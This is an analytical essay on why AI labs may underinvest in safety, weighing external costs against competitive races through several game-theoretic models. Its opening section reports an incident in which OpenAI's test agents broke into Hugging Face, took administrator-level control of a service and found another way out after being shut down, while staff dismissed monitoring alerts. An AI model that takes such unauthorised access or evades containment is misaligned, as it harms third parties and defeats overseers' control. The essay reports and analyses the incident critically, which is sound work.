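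The law may yet make OpenAI bear more of the cost. On September 29 a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued the company in California. The group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), which is the external-cost diagnosis stated as a legal claim. The group says it had to divert its own work and resources to respond to the incident. It wants a court order against similar conduct in future, so Hugging Face would not necessarily receive any money if the group won. A California law from 2025 helps such cases because defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But the suit also alleges that OpenAI's staff knew about the unauthorized access or willfully ignored it, which may be hard to prove. Delangue saw no malicious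 intent. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November, Farrell (2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*) reported on a lawsuit over the same incident.

The attack shows that a lab's testing can harm people who are not its customers. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI took too little care *because* outsiders would bear the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by the agents, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. They may have misjudged the danger, and a lab that expected to pay for all the harm might have made the same mistake. According to OpenAI's report, the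 leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications with one another, which supports this reading.

OpenAI did act quickly once its own systems were disrupted. Late on July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service. The next day the company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it had found. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents found another way out the following day. The contrast with June 27 fits a lab that reacts mainly to its own losses. But by July 5 OpenAI also had much stronger evidence of danger, since its staff had discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Records showing that OpenAI considered a precaution and rejected it because of its cost would be better evidence for the external-cost explanation.

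### When customers push for safety

Harm to customers is different, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Tsoy models a provider that sells an AI model to competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for consumers.

Firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, and they exceed that level by a larger proportion when there are more of them. If, as before, the firms' products are moderately similar and doubling the safety data halves the risk of accidents, and if the firms do their own safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that ten competing firms each aim for twice as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit. This is also 3 percent more than the level that maximizes market welfare, whereas two firms would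 aim for less than the welfare-maximizing level. But more competitors also leave each firm with less profit, so the amount of safety data each aims for falls even as it rises relative to these benchmarks.

Tsoy assumes that the provider, which represents the AI lab, pays nothing directly when its model causes an accident. In the one-lab model, that would mean a *θ* of zero and no safety spending. Tsoy's provider still invests in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and it can charge them for part of the added value. This is an objection to the simple external-cost explanation, since even a lab that faced no legal liability would have a commercial reason to prevent the accidents its customers care about.

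How far the provider underinvests depends on how much of the gain it keeps. If the firms pay by subscription, that share equals its bargaining power, which acts much like *θ*. Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the provider must collect four times as much data to double its effect on the firms' safety, and the firms also do some safety training themselves. The provider then collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has chosen how much to collect. Tsoy finds similar behavior in a version where the provider is liable for accidents.

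Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. The results also depend on accidents costing so little that extra safety training changes a firm's costs only slightly, so they can't show that the market would deal with an accident on the scale of the $1,000 billion example.

The fees also can't reflect harm that customers never notice. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A travel agency that uses an OpenAI chatbot lost nothing in the attack and would have had little reason to pay a higher fee to prevent it.

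## Diagnosing a race

A race can lower a lab's safety effort even when the lab itself bears all the danger. Some critics of the race explanation deny this. They point out that companies often compete by being safer, as car makers do, and hold that competition does damage only where part of the harm falls on outsiders. Allan Dafoe answers that people can rationally accept more risk to themselves to keep up when a contest becomes more intense.

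He compares this with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays his own bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. No bidder can pass his costs on to another, yet together they waste money, and they waste more when the prize is more valuable. As with business stealing, each ignores the loss he causes the others, so they spend too much trying to win.

An assessor can diagnose an external cost by asking who bears the losses from an accident, but diagnosing a race requires finding out how much a lab's chance of winning falls when it takes more care than its rivals.

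### Competitive pressure

Dafoe calls this sensitivity competitive pressure. He describes it as the rate at which a lab's probability of winning rises as it invests more in winning while its rivals' investment stays the same.

Suppose two labs compete for a $1 billion prize, and each could skip its last week of testing. Skipping it would add $20 million to the lab's own expected losses and nothing to anyone else's. If a week's head start raises the lab's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, the expected gain is $10 million, so the lab keeps testing. If the head start raises it by 5 points, the expected gain is $50 million, so the lab skips the week. Its rival does the same, so neither gets a head start, and each is $20 million worse off with the same chance of winning as before.

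Extra effort barely changes a lab's chance of winning if the contest is close to a lottery, or if the lab is very far ahead or behind. It can change that chance a lot when labs are nearly level. A large prize and several rivals therefore don't establish a race without evidence that a short delay would change the result.

Dafoe expects that as pressure rises, some competitors will drop out because they can't keep up, and those who stay will put more into winning and less into everything else they value. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the race as an all-pay contest and likewise found that only the most competitive teams take part.

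The critics are right about precautions that help a lab win customers. Dafoe suggests reserving the word "safety" for precautions that do not also improve performance. These are roughly what the narrow count of a lab's safety work includes, and a race puts them at risk.

### Skill, caution and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

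A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams is *e*. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the winner, so a team gains little by being careless.

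Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e* to it, so it gains *ε* · *s* · *e*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

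*s* = *µ* / (*e* · *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The calculation changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the most capable team leads the second by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, and doing so would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s* · (1 − *e*). The second team holds back only if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. When the two teams are almost level, *Δ* is close to zero and the winner takes almost no precautions.

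If teams in the model know only their own capability, the less capable ones take more risks to compensate. The table gives the probability of a disaster for some illustrative values.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
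| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

*Calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and so does a smaller role for skill. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

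Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information raises the risk. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, though the last row of the table shows that knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this finding with two cases in which information may lower the risk. A lab that overestimates its rival may neglect safety more than it would if it knew the truth, and a lab that learns it is far behind may give up.

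All the danger in this model comes from rivalry. The only drawback of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, so with no enmity every team would choose complete safety. Real precautions also cost money and delay sales, so labs can underinvest in safety for other reasons.

### How the number of firms matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its staff and computing power between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that strikes every firm whoever causes it, but it also delays the firm and makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

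In the model, if the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing.

In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explained why a firm would stay in the race. A firm that quit would still suffer the catastrophe if another firm caused it, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

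Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 10 to a firm, doom is worth −90 to every firm, and losing a race that ends safely is worth 0. Whoever builds AGI has a 12 percent chance of causing doom. Building AGI is then worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90, or −2, so a firm alone in the market would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −10.8, because the firm faces the same 12 percent chance of doom with no chance of winning. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −6.4, so the firm joins, even though it would have preferred that nobody build AGI.

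Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous that AGI is reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then increase both speed and safety.

Adding competitors can make a race less dangerous, as Polborn found in an earlier model (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025). Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe follows if the least restricted one crosses an unknown limit. A lone developer would be more careful than competing ones, but the danger is greatest with two competitors, at least when the players value winning much less than they fear the catastrophe. This is because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. The term for this effect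 falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten.

The two models differ mainly in whether safety uses up resources. In Polborn's model, a player can tighten its restrictions without spending any, and the only drawback is a lower chance of winning. In the 2026 model, firms have to spend limited resources on safety. To judge whether another competitor would make a race worse, an assessor therefore has to find out whether the labs are short of resources for safety or are holding back precautions they have ample resources to take.

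### When rivals can watch and respond

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each competitor decides once, but real labs can see what their rivals release and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two such firms would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero, which is a pause, and full speed. A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises steadily at less than full speed. There is no danger unless the frontier is above the threshold. While it is, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk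 may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but it still rises if both advance together. The firms can both race, or they can both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as the threshold.

Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 50 percent a year and reduces its rival's by 30 percent. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 20 percent a year. If the threshold moves at 60 percent of full speed and both firms keep to it, their profits grow by 12 percent a year. Pacing lowers each firm's annual profit growth by 8 percentage points and removes the risk of disaster. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant once the frontier is above the threshold.

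| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Which can last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 | 10.0 | Racing only |
| 12% | 7.7 | 5.9 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 7.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

*Illustrative figures. Values are in years of current profit, with future profit discounted at 25 percent a year and both firms starting at the safety threshold.*

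When the risk is below 8 percent a year, the growth from racing is worth more than the safety from pacing. A firm that races does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, because it sets the frontier itself and earns more if its rival lags behind. No plan to pace forever can hold, since either firm would do better by abandoning it.

At 12 percent, both firms prefer pacing, and each can be willing to pace because it expects the other to race if it races itself. But racing can also last. Suppose one firm has a small lead and its rival races whatever happens. The leader could stay at the threshold until the rival caught up, and nobody would be in danger in the meantime. However, the leader would give up 20 points of growth in its own profit each year (40 percent of 50) and lose its lead, in return for only a temporary period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's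 examples, a leader that tries this earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

Above 20 percent, even a temporary period of safety is worth the lost growth. The leader would slow down even if its rival always raced, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone).

Faster progress on safety also favors pacing, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold moved at 80 percent of full speed instead of 60, the two cutoffs would fall from 8 and 20 percent to 4 and 10 percent. A yearly risk of 12 percent would then rule out permanent racing. Where risk grows with distance above the threshold, patience also favors pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

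The starting point also matters. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause would have to be long, and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout it. The firms may then keep racing, even at a level of risk where they could have paced themselves had they started earlier. Pacing is also harder to sustain when the firms can't see each other's progress.

Two labs running at full speed are not necessarily in a race trap. When risk is low, both may prefer full speed to a joint slowdown, in which case they already reach their joint optimum. They may still fall short of the social optimum because a disaster could also impose losses on the public, an external cost. Fudenberg and Koh leave out these losses and count only the firms' lost profits.

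The model covers only delay, which is one part of safety effort. The threshold rises at a fixed rate however much the firms spend, so they can't buy faster progress on safety. Gan builds on several of these models and separates the contest for the prize from the labs' impatience and from the shared-hazard externality.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab races even if it is certain that its rival will pause. A stag hunt is a more hopeful game. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but prefers the rabbit if the other won't. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are therefore both stable outcomes, and the hunters prefer the first.

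An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple way to tell which game two developers are playing when each decides whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Winning is worth *W* if the AI stays under control, losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth *L*, and doom is worth *D*, a negative number. The probability of doom if anyone builds is *q*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If neither builds, both get 0.

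A developer whose rival pauses can also pause and get 0. If it builds alone, it gets

(1 − *q*) · *W* − *q* · |*D*|,

where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. Pausing is better when this is less than 0, which happens when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. It falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good.

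The next table shows one developer's payoffs on either side of the 10 percent threshold. The payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for losing, and −90 for doom.

| What the two developers do | Payoff to the first at a 5% risk of doom | Payoff to the first at a 12% risk of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first builds | 5 | −2 |
| Only the second builds | −14 | −19.6 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −10.8 |

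At 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. At 12 percent, it is a stag hunt, because a developer does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, and by building if it expects its rival to build. When a developer expects its rival to build, the danger of doom cancels out of the comparison between building and pausing, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

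Trust can therefore help in a stag hunt, though a developer may need a lot of it. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. With the payoffs in the table, pausing is the better bet if

*p* > (1 − *q*) · *W* / (*q* · |*D*|).

Mutual restraint becomes possible once the risk of doom crosses the threshold, but if the risk is only just above it, a little doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race. At a 12 percent risk, a developer will hold back only if it is more than 81 percent sure that its rival will too, while at a 30 percent risk it needs to be only 26 percent sure.

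The threshold assumes, among other things, that racing doesn't make doom more likely, although hurried work is the main reason to worry about a race. If racing does raise the risk, the number to compare with the threshold is still *q*, the risk when a developer builds alone, rather than the risk in a race. Suppose the risk is 6 percent for an unhurried developer building alone and 15 percent in a race. Using 15 percent would suggest a stag hunt. But at 6 percent, with the table's values for *W* and *D*, building against a paused rival would still be worth 4, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

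The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. If the loser's AI could also cause doom, joining a race would add to the danger. With a high enough risk, each side would then pause even if its rival kept building. The essay further assumes that nothing happens while both sides pause, but a third developer that kept building would make pausing much less valuable.

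Another objection is that the people who decide may not share these values or risk estimates. One reader pointed out that, for an individual leader, rapid success might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might value winning as highly as he fears doom, which would put the threshold at 50 percent. The essay replies that most heads of leading Western labs have publicly taken the danger seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible.

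Those statements are consistent with either game. A leader who puts the risk at 3 percent is in a stag hunt only if he thinks doom is more than 32 times as bad as winning is good. Suppose one leader estimates 12 percent and the other 3 percent, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The second will then build even if he is sure that the first will pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split in a model of two states that differ in capability. For some parameter values, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the weaker one races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player has even more influence, because its preferences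 alone determine whether a given level of restraint can last.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Fear of losing the race raises the amount of trust a developer needs in its rival. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10 in the 12 percent case, a developer would have to be 93 percent sure that its rival would pause, up from 81 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on the value of losing, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has paused.

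### How much being first is worth

All these models assume that being first brings a large reward, but the advantages of arriving second may cancel it out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that when one developer races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

A weaker first-mover advantage makes the race milder in several of the models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) links this advantage to the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, since a firm that loses little by coming second would prefer a rival's success to a disaster. In the example above, halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capability cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent. If winning were worth 2 instead of 10 in the stag hunt, the threshold would drop from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Roussel and colleagues find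 that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is stable even if a catastrophe would do less damage.

Those who think the advantage is large reply that advanced AI will be unlike earlier products. The essay on the stag hunt quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently behind. He expected the leader to pull ahead through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and threaten to retaliate, but in his view a country that loses the race to AGI has no way to respond.

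These arguments are about the race to a decisive technology, mostly between states. They have little bearing on a lab that releases a customer-service chatbot a month after its competitor. An assessor therefore has to identify which prize the labs are supposedly racing for. A lab may face little pressure over its current products and still cut corners because it believes that an early lead in research will become permanent. Even a mistaken belief is enough to affect its choices. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues starts from firms that *believe* there is enormous value in being first.

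A small prize doesn't rule out a race either. In Polborn's model, players take extreme risks for a prize they value very little if a slight technical edge is almost certain to decide who wins. In the two-lab example, a $100 million prize would still justify skipping the week of testing if the head start raised the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. To argue that there is no race, a lab would have to show that a short delay rarely changes who wins, or that it would lose less by coming second than by cutting its tests.

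## Measuring each part when both are present

An assessor who finds both a race and an external cost may want to know how much of the shortfall each explains. In a November 2026 working paper, Gan works out how much of the pressure to go fast comes from impatience for profit, how much from the shared-hazard externality and how much from the contest for a prize.

### The race in Gan's model

Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all of a lab's machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Every lab's compute doubles every six months.

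A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The danger grows with the AI's capability and with how fast it improves, while safety research steadily reduces the danger. A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer there. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

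If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a valuable business, and one also wins commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

The hurdle is the cut in cumulative hazard that a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly risks over the takeoff period. It gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. A hurdle of 1 percent a month means that the lab wants *H* to fall by 0.01 for each month it waits. Gan states every hurdle as the cut that would follow if all three labs took the extra month. A lab that waits alone achieves a third of that cut.

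### Deriving the hurdle

These dollar figures are illustrative but keep Gan's proportions. Each lab's business is worth $100 billion, and the prize is worth another $300 billion. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it has $200 billion at stake.

A lab that arrives a month early gets its money sooner, which at Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year is worth $0.5 billion, or 0.25 percent of its stake. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth about $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its stake. Together the gains come to 2.75 percent.

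The lab weighs this gain against the added danger to its own stake and ignores the danger to the other two labs. If it waits a month alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent.

The general formula uses four quantities. *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) is roughly the percentage by which a month's lead raises a lab's odds against a rival. The prize makes up a share *π* of everything the labs have at stake. If *V* is the hazard that one more month from every lab would remove, a racing lab is indifferent about waiting when

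*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

racing hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule affects all the labs equally, so no lab's odds of winning change. The labs as a group also count the whole hazard, so their hurdle is *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high, and Gan divides it as follows.

| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Three labs, percent a month |
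|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Shared-hazard externality | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.50 |
| Total | *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 8.25 |

*With r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half.*

Each extra month of delay is worth less than the last, because less danger is left to remove. The labs keep slowing down until the value of another month falls to their hurdle. Racing labs stop slowing down early, when another month of delay by all three would still lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

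### Taking the causes away one at a time

Gan measures how much each cause contributes to the danger by removing that cause from the model and letting the labs choose again. To remove the contest, Gan awards the prize by lottery, so speed doesn't help a lab win it. If the shared-hazard externality is removed instead, the labs still compete, but each takes full account of the hazard its own research adds for everyone.

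| | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes (racing) | 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No shared-hazard externality | 1 × 2.75 = 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither cause (common rule) | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

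*Gan's results for three labs. The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.*

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest accounts for 63 points, or 91 percent of the drop. If the externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for 27 points, or 39 percent of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

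The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, as the second column of the table shows. The externality makes each lab count only a third of the danger, which triples its hurdle. The contest raises the private gain from a month's speed from 0.25 to 2.75 percent, which makes the hurdle 11 times as high. Removing either cause therefore lowers the hurdle by much less if the other has already been removed.

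This also affects how to read the 7.5 percent in the breakdown of the hurdle. If labs counted all the hazard they added, the contest would add only 2.5 percentage points. The other 5 points arise only when both causes are present. Gan's breakdown assigns all of them to the contest, which is why the contest appears to make up 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle.

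Averaging the two orders splits the joint effect equally between the two causes. Game theorists call the result a Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of cooperation. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but the model provides no basis for attributing half of the joint effect to each cause.

### When the risk is lower

The 75 percent figure is an assumption about how dangerous the takeoff would be at full speed. Gan repeats the exercise with 25 percent.

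| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability with both causes | 75% | 25% |
| Without the contest | 12% | 10% |
| Without the shared-hazard externality | 33% | 8% |
| Under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average | 65% | 44% |

*The 10 and 8 percent follow from the shares that Gan reports.*

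At the lower risk, a month of delay removes less danger, so it takes a weaker incentive for labs to skip it. A hurdle of 1.7 percent a month is enough to make them race at the same pace. Discounting and the externality still account for 0.75 percentage points of that hurdle, which leaves about 1 point for the contest instead of 7.5. On average, the externality then explains more than half of the gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the diagnosis depends on the level of risk.

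The contest's share of the gap keeps falling as the assumed risk falls. If Gan removes the contest first, it explains 58 percent of the gap at a full-speed risk of 20 percent and 35 percent at 15 percent. Below about 11.8 percent the method stops working, because discounting and the externality alone would push the labs past the assumed pace. Speed may still help a lab win at those lower risks, but the assumed pace can't be used to estimate how much.

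Many experts' estimates are near or below that limit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Gan argues that the risk in the model should be higher than such estimates because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. That is a fair point, but someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe still can't use this method to split the blame between external cost and the race.

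### How Gan fits the contest

Gan infers the strength of the contest from an assumption rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and calculates that a month of delay would be worth 8.3 percent at that pace. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan sets the contest to supply the rest. The 94 percent figure follows almost directly from that choice.

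The contest's share therefore includes anything else that makes labs hurry. Labs would move just as fast with no prize if they saw only one eleventh of the true danger, or if they discounted the future at 33 percent a year instead of 3. Even a 12 percent rate, which is not extreme for a technology company, would lower the contest's part of the hurdle from 7.5 to 5.25 points and raise the common rule's hurdle from 0.25 to 1 percent a month.

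The fit also can't separate the size of the prize from the importance of being early. Gan assumes that the prize is half of everything at stake, which implies that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the prize were a quarter, a year's lead would have to multiply those odds by 6 to produce the same race. An assessor with evidence about either number could work out the other and check whether it is believable.

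Small errors in estimating how decisive the contest is make a large difference to the predicted outcome. If the contest were half as decisive and nothing else changed, labs would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, and the catastrophe probability would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 percent, the maximum.

### The other inputs

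Several of the model's inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The example has three companies, a takeoff lasting a year and a half, and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. Regulation based on risk assessments lowers that chance to about 40 percent. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and calls itself "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

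Gan uses the 40 percent differently, as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. In the model, this determines how quickly safety research reduces danger, and so how much a month is worth. If the remaining risk were above about 49 percent, or the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no contest strength could reproduce the assumed pace.

Gan's model is also limited because it holds each lab to a single research share. The AI Futures Project objects to real rules of this kind because most of the delay they produce comes early, when AI is less capable, whereas delay is most useful late in the takeoff. A better-designed rule might therefore achieve more than the common rule in Gan's model.

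Foreign competitors could also shorten the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development halted. If American labs could delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule in Gan's model would lower the catastrophe probability only to 47 percent. Removing either cause alone would make the labs want to wait longer than 12 months, so whichever cause was removed first would account for the whole gap, and removing the other would change nothing.

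Gan varied the other inputs one at a time. Removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. The contest's share, averaged over both orders of removal, fell below half only when the risk was 25 percent. The result is therefore fairly robust within the model, but all the variants share the same basic structure.

The work also has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for checking it. Readers can check the hurdles by hand, as above, but the catastrophe probabilities depend on the code.

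### Counting harm to the public

The dollar example includes only the $600 billion of the labs' own value that a catastrophe destroys. Gan's common rule is therefore a joint optimum for the labs, and the externality is only part of the full external cost.

Jones's figures give a sense of how large the missing part could be. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost Americans about 118 years of output. Even if the labs' combined stake were worth ten years of American output, a very generous assumption, the public would lose almost 12 times as much as the labs.

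Suppose the public's loss is ten times the labs' loss. A lab that counted harm to the public as well as to labs would give the danger 11 times as much weight as one that counted only harm to labs. Its hurdle would fall from 2.75 to 0.25 percent a month, the same as under the common rule, even though the contest is as intense as before.

The split is then quite different. Removing the whole external cost first would lower the catastrophe probability from 75 percent to about 6 percent, whereas removing only the shared-hazard externality lowers it to 33 percent. The social optimum would be somewhere below 6 percent, and anywhere in that range the contest's average share of the gap is about 46 percent, down from 65 percent. External cost would be the slightly larger cause even at the high level of risk.

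This calculation assumes that the public loses nothing by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom might live much longer if a safe superintelligence arrived in time. Its simplest model gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, which implies a death rate of about 0.2 percent a month. If success would extend their lives by centuries, waiting a month helps them only if it cuts the hazard by about that much.

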